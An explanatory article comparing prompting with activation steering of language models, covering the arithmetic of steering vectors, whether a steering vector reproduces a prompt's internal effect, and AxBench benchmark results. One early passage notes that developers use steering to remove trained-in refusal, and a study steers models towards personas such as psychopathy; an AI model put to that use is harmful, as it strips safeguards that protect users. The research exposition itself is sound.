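# Prompting and activation steering compared: the cost, reliability and persistence of guidance for language models

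## What are the two ways of guiding a language model?

A large language model writes by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next. Two families of methods can change how it replies, for example by making it briefer or quicker to refuse, without retraining it, which would alter its weights, the billions of stored numbers that training produced. Prompting puts behavioural instructions or examples, written as ordinary text, into the context window, which holds all the text the model has to work from. Activation steering keeps the text the same and changes the numbers the model computes internally while it runs. Prompting is the default, and *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) calls it "the de facto way of controlling LMs". Steering is still mostly a research technique.

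Suppose the operator of a health website wants its chatbot to give a short answer when a visitor asks "How do vaccines work?" The operator can write "Answer using at most three sentences" in the system prompt, the text that a deployer places before the user's first message. Alternatively, the operator can prepare a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that captures how the model's internal state differs when it is about to give a brief answer. The operator's software adds this list to the numbers in the model's internal state while the model processes the question, so the prompt doesn't need to mention length. If both methods work, the visitor gets a similar short answer either way.

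Goedecke complains in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* that there is little point in steering a model's verbosity when one could simply ask. Brevity is still a good example because anyone can count the sentences in a reply. The case for steering is stronger when the behaviour is hard to ask for. Several developers who responded to Goedecke's post gave the example of trained-in refusal, which steering can remove and prompting generally cannot.

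### From text to the next token

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) experiments on these and other open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each layer computes a correction to each token's vector and adds it, so each token has one running vector throughout the stack. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

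Each layer makes two corrections. One comes from a small network that handles every token separately. The other comes from attention, the only step at which information moves between tokens. Attention computes three further vectors from each activation: a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the values. For a single attention head (a layer runs many side by side), Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give the output as

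output = Σ aⱼ · valueⱼ / Σ aⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(query · keyⱼ / √d)

where j runs over the available tokens and d is the number of entries in a key. In the vaccine example, the tokens of "at most three sentences" have keys and values like any others. When the model computes the first word of its reply, the query at that position gives those tokens some weight, and some of their content enters the running vector. The instruction has no other route into the reply's activations, as Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, observe.

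Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a token's keys and values stay fixed once the model has computed them. The model stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. It first processes the whole input and fills the cache (prefill), then generates the reply one token at a time, adding each new token's keys and values to the cache (decode). A system prompt therefore goes through prefill once, and its cached keys and values remain available for the whole reply. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, add that a deployer can compute those entries ahead of time and reuse them across many requests.

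### Adding a direction

In its commonest form, activation steering is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation of one token at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and the number α is the steering strength. The next layer receives h′ in place of h, so the change affects everything the model computes for that token in later layers. Setting α to zero leaves the model unchanged, which gives experimenters a control. A negative α steers the model in the opposite direction, in this case towards longer answers.

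Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation*, found that steering works best at middle layers. They also count the adjustable steering strength, α, as an advantage over prompting. Raising α from 1 to 1.1 is a finer adjustment than changing a prompt from "be brief" to "be very brief".

Steering strength has no standard scale, though. Bhandari and Wade measured the average length of the residual-stream vector at the layer they steered and got 267.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B. A steering vector large enough to overwhelm Llama's activations would barely change Qwen's, so the same strength setting may have very different effects in different experiments.

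The usable range can also be narrow. Bhandari and Wade made a vector from verbose and terse examples, close to the brevity aim here, and used it to change the length of step-by-step reasoning in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They could lengthen the reasoning gradually until the output hit the token limit or collapsed. They could shorten it by only 12 to 30 per cent, depending on the model, before the models abruptly began returning empty replies. The percentages are rough because they tested about ten prompts at each strength, but noise is a less likely explanation for the abrupt change.

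### Building the vector from examples

The standard recipe for v is a subtraction. Difference-in-means takes one set of examples that show a behaviour and another set that do not, records the model's activations on both at the same layer, and subtracts the averages:

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) pair each request with a copy that adds an instruction, and record the activation at the last token of each input. This way of choosing examples suits the vaccine case. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this table uses only two, with invented numbers, to show the arithmetic.

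| Request | Activation without "answer briefly" | Activation with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | (1, 4) | (4, 2) | (3, −2) |
| What causes tides? | (3, 5) | (5, 5) | (2, 0) |
| How does a bank make money? | (2, 3) | (6, 2) | (4, −1) |
| Mean | (2, 4) | (5, 3) | (3, −1) |

So v = (3, −1). The rows differ because the requests are about different things. Averaging over many requests removes most of that variation and leaves whatever the instruction changed every time.

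Suppose the vaccine question, given without the instruction, has an activation of (1, 5). With α = 1, the steered activation is (4, 4), which is among the values that the written instruction produced. With α = 0.5, it is (2.5, 4.5), about halfway to those values. With α = 10, it is (31, −5), which is far from anything the model computed for the six example inputs, so we shouldn't expect the later layers to produce sensible text.

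For format instructions, such as a demand for JSON output, Stolfo and colleagues calculate α instead of guessing it. They measure how far along the direction of v the activations lie, on average, when the instruction is present, and push each new activation exactly that far. In the toy example, this rule gives α = 1.4 and a steered activation of (5.2, 3.6). Length has no single right amount, so they tried a range of strengths for length instructions. Both methods still depend on a written instruction, but the model sees it only during preparation.

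This recipe dates from 2023. Researchers had altered language models' activations to control their output in 2020 and 2022, but those methods needed a trained classifier or a separate optimisation for every vector. In August 2023 Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (a later title of the paper on the adjustable α), got a working vector from a single pair of prompts, "Love" minus "Hate". With that vector added, a model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. That October Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the wider field in *Representation Engineering*. In December Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead of using one. Later work usually cites that paper as Rimsky and colleagues (2024).

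Averaging removes noise, but not a difference that runs through the whole set. If the terse examples are also rude, v will push towards rudeness. To guard against this, Panickssery and colleagues use pairs of multiple-choice questions that are identical except for the final answer letter, which matches the behaviour in one copy and its opposite in the other. They take the activation at that letter. Another approach is to train v on examples of the desired replies. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe trained vectors as more effective than subtracted ones, though they require a training run.

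### Every token, a few tokens, or the cache

The equation doesn't specify which tokens to steer. Full-sequence steering adds the vector to the prompt tokens during prefill and to every generated token during decode. Stolfo and colleagues do this on the grounds that models tend to stray from instructions as they generate more text. Panickssery and colleagues steer only the tokens after the prompt. Either way, the software has to add the vector at every step of the reply.

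Prompt-only steering edits activations only during prefill, while the model processes the prompt. Bao and colleagues got their best balance between effect and quality by editing four tokens, the first two and last two of the prompt. No token in the reply is edited, but the edits still affect it because the layers above them compute keys and values from the altered activations, and the model caches these. Every later token attends to the cached keys and values, much as it would to those of an instruction. Zhu and Zhu work out this similarity mathematically for single attention heads.

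Belitsky and colleagues edit the cache directly. They let prefill run as normal and then, in every layer, add one vector to the stored key and another to the stored value at a single token position:

K* = K + cₖSₖ and V* = V + cᵥSᵥ

The two S vectors again come from difference-in-means, this time over keys and values, and the two c's are strengths. Edits to the residual stream can compound, because each one carries through the remaining layers and into later tokens. The model does not recompute cached entries, so an edit in one layer does not add to the edit in the layer below. Belitsky and colleagues say this is why their method tolerates imprecise settings. A related technique, V-Steer, from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), scales the cached values of prompt tokens up or down. It adds no new direction, so it works with what the prompt already contains.

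### What shows, and who can do it

An instruction is text, so anyone who can see the full context can read it, notice that it is badly worded, or find it in a log months later. The log of a steered conversation contains the vaccine question and the short answer, but not the reason the answer is short. To find that reason, an investigator would have to inspect the software that runs the model or the activations themselves.

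A steering vector can be partly interpreted. Stolfo and colleagues projected theirs onto the model's vocabulary and found that the vector for JSON output favoured tokens such as "json" and opening brackets. But a vector may have no equivalent prompt. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) similarly states that no text produces the cache state created by shifting cached values.

The two methods also require different access to the model. Prompting requires only the ability to send it text. Steering requires control of the running model, both to record the activations that go into v and to change activations during a computation. Most people and companies use the strongest models through an API, which takes in and returns text but doesn't give them that control. Turner and colleagues list this among their method's limitations. Goedecke notes that only OpenAI could find or offer steering vectors for GPT-5.5.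 Developers who run an open-weight model on local hardware have that control. DwarfStar 4, a program that runs only the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has a basic verbosity setting built in.

Academic researchers can steer only models they can download and afford to run, so most direct comparisons of the two methods use models of roughly 2 to 32 billion parameters. Few people outside the companies that build the largest commercial models can test how the methods compare on them.

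### Cost, reliability and persistence as quantities

Cost covers preparation and running. Preparation includes computing time, writing or collecting examples, and scoring test replies during tuning. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, but Bao and colleagues report that choosing a vector's strength can take hundreds of sampled replies. Writing a good prompt also takes trial and error, but papers rarely report how much. Wu measures the running costs of both methods in extra memory and extra arithmetic operations.

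Guidance can also cost the model some of its other abilities. Here the fair comparison holds the effect constant, because any method looks harmless at a strength where it does almost nothing. Bhandari and Wade find the strength α* at which steering reaches a fixed level of effect and report

loss = accuracy at α = 0 − accuracy at α*

on a set of school mathematics problems.

Reliability is the share of requests on which the reply does what the operator wanted. An average can hide how often that happens. Suppose an operator wants answers of about 100 words, and unguided answers run to 200. One method brings every answer down to 100 words, while another cuts half of them to 10 words and leaves the rest at 190. Both methods average 100 words, but only the first gives the operator what she asked for. Researchers also need to measure coherence, or how fluent and sensible a reply is, because even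 an empty reply would pass a test such as "at most three sentences". They usually have another model score it. Bhandari and Wade exclude failed outputs from their length figures and report the failure rate separately.

Persistence is the same score measured later, for example after 500 generated tokens as well as 50, or at the twentieth turn of a conversation as well as the first. Researchers call a weakening or change over that span drift. An unguided model's answers may also get longer or shorter as a conversation goes on, so the score at turn twenty means little without an unguided run of the same conversation for comparison. The methods also differ in what is still acting on the model by then. The written instruction is still in the context, and a full-sequence vector is still being added at every token. A prompt-only edit ended before the first word of the reply, so it affects later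 text only through the cached keys and values and the text the model has produced since.

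## Does a prompt do inside the model what an activation edit does?

Difference-in-means can build a steering vector from the effect of a written instruction, but the vector and the instruction make only partly the same change inside the model. The effect of any prompt can be written as a set of changes to activations. These changes vary from token to token, and a steering vector is at best their average.

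### A prompt as a series of edits

Heyman and Vandeputte show how to do the rewriting. In the vaccine example, the model first writes a reply with "Answer using at most three sentences" in its context. The experimenter then gives the model the question without the instruction, followed by the same finished reply, and records the activations again. The reply has to stay the same, because otherwise the subtraction would pick up the difference between two texts as well as the effect of the instruction. For token i of the reply, at a chosen layer, the edit is

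Δᵢ = (activation with the instruction) − (activation without it)

Adding Δᵢ to the unprompted activation gives the prompted one. This is true for any prompt and any model, because any two vectors differ by some third vector. We learn something about prompting only if the edits have a simple form.

The prompt's edits would be equivalent to ordinary steering, h′ = h + αv, if two assumptions held. The first is that all the edits point in a single direction, so that Δᵢ = cᵢv, where cᵢ is a separate number for each token. The second is that the edits are all the same size, so that every cᵢ equals the same α.

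A prompt changes the activations of some tokens much more than others, whereas a constant steering vector adds the same amount at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the prompt's effect at layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, on replies that they had prompted towards sycophancy, or flattering agreement with the user. Some tokens' activations changed a great deal and others barely changed, and the same was true of other traits and models. The large changes tended to fall at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could become more or less sycophantic. An instruction to be brief would probably be similarly uneven, with most of its effect at the end of a sentence, where the model either stops or starts another, and very little halfway through a word such as "immunity".

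### Letting the activation set the strength

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore keep the single direction and let the size vary:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Here w is a second list of numbers and b is a single number, both learned for each behaviour. The product w·h scores how much the current activation resembles those on which the instruction acts strongly. If w·h + b is negative, the edit is zero. The idea comes from attention, and w stands in for one of the instruction's keys. The operator can still strengthen or weaken the whole effect with α.

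To train these numbers for a personality trait, Heyman and Vandeputte combined five wordings of an instruction with 20 questions and sampled ten replies to each combination. They discarded replies that were incoherent or did not show the trait, so the method imitates prompting only where prompting worked. In the most direct form of training, they adjusted v, w and b to bring the edited activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. One version edits a single layer, and another edits every layer, which is closer to a prompted run, where later layers also attend to the instruction.

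They then measured the remaining gap on questions they had kept out of training:

relative error = size of (prompt's edit − imitation's edit) / size of prompt's edit

A perfect imitation of the prompt has an error of 0, and leaving the model unchanged has an error of 1. The error between one wording and another serves as a baseline, because all five wordings ask for the same trait and so ought to have similar effects. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the version that edits every layer had a clearly lower error than this baseline from layer 10 onwards, so by this measure it was closer to the prompt than a paraphrase was.

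That is a good result, though comparing the imitation with a paraphrase probably makes it look better than it is. The imitation was trained on all five wordings together, and an average is generally closer to the members of a group than the members are to each other. Still, the comparison shows that one direction per layer with a variable strength captures most of what these instructions have in common.

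Among the less faithful methods, those that edited only one layer had errors above 1 at that layer, which is worse than no steering, but below 1 in later layers. Constant vectors applied at every layer also ended up with low errors. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers partly correct a crude edit and redistribute its effect to the right tokens. This would help explain why constant steering works even though it bears little resemblance to a prompt at the point where it is applied.

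A steering vector can also help imitate a prompt's effect on activations without showing what the prompt does at that layer. Constant and variable-strength methods that edited every layer both produced activations close to the prompted ones, but their learned vectors pointed in largely unrelated directions. To find out what the prompt does at a given layer, Heyman and Vandeputte recommend replacing one layer at a time in a run that is otherwise still prompted.

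### How good is the best constant vector?

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a piece of context affects a simple transformer layer exactly as a small change to that layer's weights would. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to complete models with the layer designs now in common use, including those of Gemma and Llama. They also tested it on small Gemma 3 models, using prompts such as a request for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. With that prompt removed and the weights altered, the model gave almost exactly the same probabilities for each next token as it had with the prompt.

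The equivalence is exact, but nobody could use it to do without the prompt, because the weight change is different for every token and calculating it requires the prompt. Goldwaser and colleagues first run the model with the full prompt and record the activations, then work out which weights would produce them without the prompt. They repeat this for each new token, and each time the change has to account for the reply so far as well as the prompt.

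In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) looked for one fixed change to use for all tokens. For the vector case, they chose the vector with the smallest total squared distance from the token-specific differences, which is their mean. The three differences in the earlier toy table were (3, −2), (2, 0) and (4, −1). Their mean is (3, −1), and its squared distances from them are 1, 2 and 1. These add up to 4, and any other vector gives a larger total. This gives a justification for difference-in-means, which researchers had adopted mainly because it worked.

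Even the best constant vector can work poorly. Suppose following an instruction requires a push of size 10 on one token and none on the next three. The best constant push is the mean, 2.5, which is too weak for the first token and needlessly disturbs the other three.

Mazzawi and colleagues tested fixed changes on Gemma 3 1B. In addition to using a steering vector, they changed a matrix of weights at each layer, which lets the effect depend on the input. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the written instruction and with the fixed change in its place.

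| Task | Written instruction | Fixed change, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply numbers | 100 | 100 |
| French word to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Spanish word to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Country to its capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |

The paper describes the results on the last three tasks as "highly comparable to full prompting", which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 31 points on capitals. In another test, the fixed change removed toxic language from sentences as well as the instruction did, but its output scored lower on similarity to reference rewrites (62 against 68). The method evidently preserves some instructions much better than others.

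Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, offer a partial explanation of what a constant vector loses. They gave models the same texts under two prompts. In one experiment, the texts were 1,920 short stories and the prompts were "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They recorded each story's activation at the last token of the input under each prompt, then tested how complicated a rule they needed to turn the first set of activations into the second. They tried a constant shift, then added rotation and uniform scaling, then separate stretching of each axis, then an affine map, which can mix all the entries of a vector, and finally a small neural network.

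The constant shift explained the largest share of the change, which supports the usual form of steering. But it moves every story by the same amount, so it cannot change the distances between them. Under the emotion prompt, stories with the same emotion move closer together. The affine map was the first rule that nearly reproduced this grouping, and the neural network improved on it only slightly. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte put the transformed activations back into the model, the shift alone changed the replies substantially, and the more flexible rules brought them closer to those the second prompt would have produced.

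Their evidence covers one token and one edited layer at a time, in three text models and three models that also take images. It complements Heyman and Vandeputte's evidence by comparing many inputs at the same token, whereas Heyman and Vandeputte compare many tokens within a reply. In both studies, a single direction accounts for a lot, and the rest depends on the activation being edited.

### Examples as evidence, steering as a head start

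Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare the methods by how they change the model's answers. They define the model's "belief" in a concept, such as a persona, as a probability that one can estimate from its answers. They treat examples in the prompt as evidence for the concept, and steering as a shift in its prior odds, the odds before any evidence comes in.

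They work with log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which are zero when the probability p is 50 per cent and negative when it is lower. With the letters adapted to those used above, their formula is

log-odds = b + aα + γNᵏ

The constant b is the starting point with no examples and no steering. N is the number of examples, and γ and k set how fast the evidence builds up. An exponent k below 1 means later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. As before, α is the steering strength, and a converts it into log-odds.

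Steering appears as a separate added term because of the linear representation hypothesis, an assumption about how models store concepts. Suppose the log-odds are a weighted sum of the entries in an activation h, written w·h + c. Adding a steering vector v with strength α changes this to w·(h + αv) + c, which adds α(w·v) to the log-odds. This amount is the same for every prompt.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. Half of the questions called for "Yes" and half for "No", so a general tendency to agree would not look like the persona. The prompt held up to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers filled in. In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula predicted the average probability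 of the persona's answer at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual values. It also predicted how many examples it took before the persona's answer became the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97.

The following illustration uses invented numbers and treats every example as equally informative (k = 1). The log-odds start at −4, each example adds 0.5, and steering adds 2.

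| Examples | Log-odds, unsteered | Probability | Log-odds, steered | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | −1 | 27% | 1 | 73% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 12 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |

The persona's answer reaches a probability of 50% after eight examples without steering and after four with it. The vector adds the same 2 units in every row, but this raises the probability by 10 percentage points with no examples and by 46 points with six. The same vector can therefore look weak or strong depending on the prompt an experimenter uses to test it.

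Each additional real example adds less evidence than the last, so a steering vector can replace more of them. If the evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, so that the log-odds were −4 + √N, the switch would come at 16 examples without steering and at four with it. The vector would then replace twelve examples instead of four.

The formula fits impressively well with only four adjustable numbers, but its scope is limited. It describes averages over many questions and treats each concept as binary, persona or no persona. The pattern held for moderate steering strengths and broke down at large ones. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, the vectors had no clear effect, and Bigelow and colleagues can't tell whether the model stores the concepts differently or their vectors were bad. The context in these tests consisted of worked examples, which can be counted. A system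 prompt usually contains an instruction instead, and the formula has no way to convert an instruction like "be brief" into a number of examples.

### A vector that matches a chat template

Context can guide a model without containing any instruction. A chat template is the fixed markup that chat software adds to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested eight chat models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on questions about themselves, such as "What does it feel like to be you?" With the template, 53 per cent of replies contained a disclaimer like "I'm just an AI", and 1 per cent described feelings or experiences. Without it, the figures were 36 and 15 per cent.

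Maczan then tried to restore the disclaimers by steering three of the models, still without the template. Maczan added a difference-in-means vector for disclaimers at a middle layer for every generated token. The table shows how often the replies contained a disclaimer.

| Model | No template | No template, vector added | Template, no vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28% | 50% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 53% | 52% |
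| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 75% | 75% |

In Llama and Gemma, the vector and the template produce disclaimers at almost exactly the same rate. This does not establish Maczan's conclusion that the template acts "like adding a fixed vector to the model's activations". Maczan built the vector from disclaiming text, so we would expect it to raise the rate however the template works. The size of the increase also depends on the steering strength. Maczan chose a strength of 2 because it had a strong effect and broke under 1 per cent of replies. In tests with the template on, a strength of 1 did almost nothing and a strength of 3 broke 15 per cent of replies.

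The disclaimer vector also seems to reproduce only part of the template's effect. Removing the template makes disclaimers rarer and talk of feelings more common. When Maczan subtracted the vector, disclaimers became rarer but talk of feelings mostly stayed the same. A separate vector for talk of feelings pointed in a rather different direction.

As a control, Maczan added random vectors of the same length. These had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen a random vector cut disclaimers by 25 percentage points, and Maczan has no confirmed explanation. The Qwen result therefore deserves less weight than the other two. Maczan also did not trace how the template produces its effect inside any of the models.

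### Where the correspondence stops

These findings concern different kinds of similarity. Goldwaser and colleagues match a prompted model exactly, but only by recalculating the change from the prompt at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte match its activations approximately, for particular traits. Bigelow and colleagues and Maczan match how often certain answers appear, but different internal processes could produce the same frequencies. Zhu and Zhu's attention-level result covers one step of the computation, with the rest of the context held fixed. Nobody has shown that a model with a fixed vector and a model with a written instruction behave alike on every input.

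*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost never produces an internal state that a prompt could also produce. A model with a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts, so prompts can produce only a finite number of activations, which are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector moves an activation to a new place in that space, and the probability that it lands exactly on one of the other points is zero. Someone could choose a vector to hit such a point at one token, but the steered run would then almost surely miss at the next token.

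Mishra and colleagues present this as an objection to Bigelow and colleagues. They argue that steering and examples may produce similar behavior but work through different mechanisms. They are right about the mechanisms, but this doesn't undermine the belief model. That model predicts answers, and two different activations can give the same probability of "Yes".

An exact match between activations is also a very demanding standard. The proof builds on an earlier result that even two different prompts almost never produce the same activation. By that standard, "be brief" and "keep it short" are not equivalent, although an operator would use either. The practical questions are how close a steered activation comes to one that some prompt produces, and whether the remaining difference affects the reply. Mishra and colleagues leave the first question to future work. Their proof also assumes exact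 arithmetic, whereas real systems round their numbers, sometimes heavily.

### Instructions that contain a number

The difference matters most in practice when an instruction has an argument, a detail that changes between requests. "Write three sections" has the argument "three". To make a steering vector for sections, an experimenter might average over requests for two, three and five of them. Averaging removes the numbers along with the topics of the requests, and leaves a direction that stands for dividing a reply into sections. At run time, the operator adds this vector while the model processes a question that doesn't mention a number. If one user wants two sections and another wants five, the model gets the same input and the same edit for both, so it has no information about how many sections each user wants.

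The operator could prepare a separate vector for each number of sections, which might be manageable for two to five. This would be impractical for an instruction to end the reply with a particular phrase, because the number of possible phrases is unlimited. Increasing the steering strength might produce more sections, but a strength of 3 wouldn't necessarily produce three.

Counting is also difficult for steering, because the model should start another section after the first but stop after the third. A constant vector that favours new sections keeps favouring them after the third. Heyman and Vandeputte's variable strength could fall to zero at that point, if the activation there carried the right signal, but it can't turn negative to discourage a fourth section. With a written instruction, the token "three" stays in the KV cache, where each new token can attend to it and to the headings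 already written.

Heyman and Vandeputte tested methods that control one attribute at a time on twelve types of format instruction. Five of those types take arguments, such as the number of bullet points or the phrase that must end the reply, and such methods have no way to specify them. When they left those five types out, one of their all-layer methods beat the written instruction in three of four models, up from one. For several types of instruction, training barely brought the edited activations closer to the prompted ones, which they take as a sign that a single direction was not enough. An operator who needs exactly three sections would do better to put the number in the prompt, even if a vector supplies the general preference for sections.

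## Which steers a single reply more strongly?

At the start of 2025, prompting was well ahead of activation steering. By May 2026, the best steering methods matched or slightly outperformed it on the benchmark that many of these comparisons use. These methods all need training, and the simple difference-in-means vector remains far behind on that benchmark. The ranking differs for other kinds of behaviour, and combining a prompt with a vector gives the best results for format instructions.

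### How AxBench scores a reply

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark AxBench to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning on a large scale. The task is to work a given concept into the answer to an unrelated request. The concepts are short descriptions such as "References to rental services and associated equipment" or "Biographical information about a person". AxBench has four subsets of 500 concepts, one for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For every concept, the guided model answers ten requests from a public collection in up to 128 tokens.

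A second model, GPT-4o-mini, acts as the judge. It rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 on how well the reply incorporates the concept, how relevant it is to the request, and how fluent it is. AxBench combines the three ratings with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The score also runs from 0 to 2, and it falls to 0 if any one rating is 0.

In one printed example, the concept is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" and the request is to explain natural selection. The table gives the ratings of three replies from Gemma-2-9B, with the ordinary mean for comparison.

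| Reply | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Ordinary mean | AxBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted: nature works like a sculptor | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Steered: natural selection "was a resounding success" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Steered too weakly: children compete on a playground | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The second reply loses a point for relevance because it describes natural selection as if it were a well-attended event. The third stays on the subject and reads reasonably well, but the judge gave it zero for the concept, which makes its overall score zero. A method can therefore score well only if its replies both include the concept and answer the question.

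The methods get similar fluency ratings. Heyman and Vandeputte broke down the scores of prompting and eight steering methods on Gemma-2-9B, and average fluency was between 1.02 and 1.13 for all nine. The ranking depends mostly on how much of the concept a method gets into the reply and how much less relevant the reply becomes as a result.

### Prompting's early lead

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a prompt for each concept and placed it before the request. These prompts were fairly elaborate. The one for positive sentiments gives examples, such as answering a question about the weather by describing the joy of a sunny day.

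The steering methods learned from 144 example replies per concept, half of which contained the concept. Wu and colleagues then tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, picked the one that scored best on five of the ten requests, and reported its score on the other five.

Averaged over the four subsets, prompting scored 0.894, the best fine-tuning method 0.741, and difference-in-means 0.239. Prompting scored highest in three of the four subsets. In the fourth, at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the best fine-tuning method scored about the same as prompting (0.701 against 0.698).

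ReFT-r1, a vector that Wu and colleagues trained to make the example replies more likely, did much better than the other steering methods. At layer 10 of the smaller model it scored 0.633, not far below prompting. At layer 20 of the larger model it scored almost the same, 0.630, but prompting rose to 1.075 because the larger model responded much better to written instructions.

### How trained steering caught up

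Later work has concentrated on that larger model at layer 20, so it is the best setting for tracking the gap between prompting and steering. All the scores below are for the same 500 concepts.

| Method | Where it acts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | The text | 1.075 |
| Difference-in-means | One layer | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | One layer | 0.630 |
| RePS, a vector trained on pairs of replies | One layer | 0.892 |
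| Trained prompt-only vector | One layer, four prompt tokens | 0.905 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate a prompt | Every layer | 1.053 |
| Variable-strength vectors trained to imitate a prompt | Every layer | 1.120 |

The first three scores date from January 2025. RePS, which followed later that year, trains a vector so that replies containing the concept become more likely than replies without it. The prompt-only score comes from Bao and colleagues, and the last two from Heyman and Vandeputte, who published in May 2026.

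Heyman and Vandeputte's results suggest that acting on every layer mattered more than varying the strength of the steering. A constant vector at a single layer, trained to reproduce the activations of a prompted model, scored 0.903. Letting its strength vary from token to token barely changed the score (0.900). Constant vectors at every layer scored 1.053, and variable strength improved on that. HyperSteer, a method from June 2025 in which a second network reads the instruction and generates the edit, had passed 1.075 before their method did, with a score of 1.091.

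Heyman and Vandeputte's lead of 0.045 is probably real, but too small for most operators to notice. When they ran the prompting baseline again, it scored 1.054 instead of 1.075, so repeating the same test can move the score by about 0.02. Their lead is at least twice that and is based on about 2,500 replies per method.

On Gemma-2-9B, the steered replies scored higher than the prompted ones for the concept (1.202 against 1.055) but lower for relevance (1.743 against 1.858). On Gemma-2-2B, steering's overall lead was larger (0.871 against 0.731), but so was its loss of relevance (1.427 against 1.760). An operator who cares more about answering the question than about the concept could reasonably prefer prompting on both models.

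Bao and colleagues got a similar result on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, where their trained prompt-only vector scored 1.102 and prompting scored 1.060. They tested only 100 concepts on this model, instead of 500, because they had limited computing resources. They say that prompting levelled off at 9 billion parameters while steering continues to improve with larger models. That may be true, but the evidence is thin because the 9- and 32-billion-parameter models come from different companies and were tested on different sets of concepts.

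The result also depends on the length of the request. Bao and colleagues repeated the comparison, with 50 concepts, on mathematics problems whose prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens. Prompting now scored 1.47 on Qwen2.5-32B, against 1.08 for the prompt-only vector, and 1.33 against 0.58 on Gemma-2-9B. Ordinary AxBench requests are very short, averaging 13 to 21 tokens in a sample they measured, so a lead on those requests is weak evidence about an assistant that has to read a long document first.

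### Who wrote the prompts, and who marked the replies

Several features of AxBench favour steering. In the original test, each steering method was tried at 14 strengths per concept and only the best result was kept, while prompting was limited to a single, unrevised prompt. A person whose first prompt produced too little of the concept would ask for more. This matters for the recent results because the best steering method's lead is on the concept rating. The trained methods also learned from dozens of example replies per concept, whereas the prompt contained only whatever examples GPT-4o-mini made up.

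On the other hand, the benchmark put difference-in-means at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues used replies by GPT-4o-mini as the examples with the concept, and replies by the Gemma model itself to different requests as the examples without it. Subtracting one average from the other would therefore give a vector for the concept mixed with a vector for sounding like GPT-4o-mini. They also chose the steering strength from five replies, which is a noisy method, so some of the strengths chosen for difference-in-means may have been poor.

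The choice of strength during training can also determine whether a trained vector works. Wu and colleagues trained a vector at a fixed strength of 1, and it scored 0.024 on Gemma-2-9B. Bao and colleagues report 0.788 for the same sort of vector trained with a range of randomly chosen strengths, and 0.821 when the strength is learned together with the direction. A poor score on AxBench can therefore reflect the training recipe more than steering itself.

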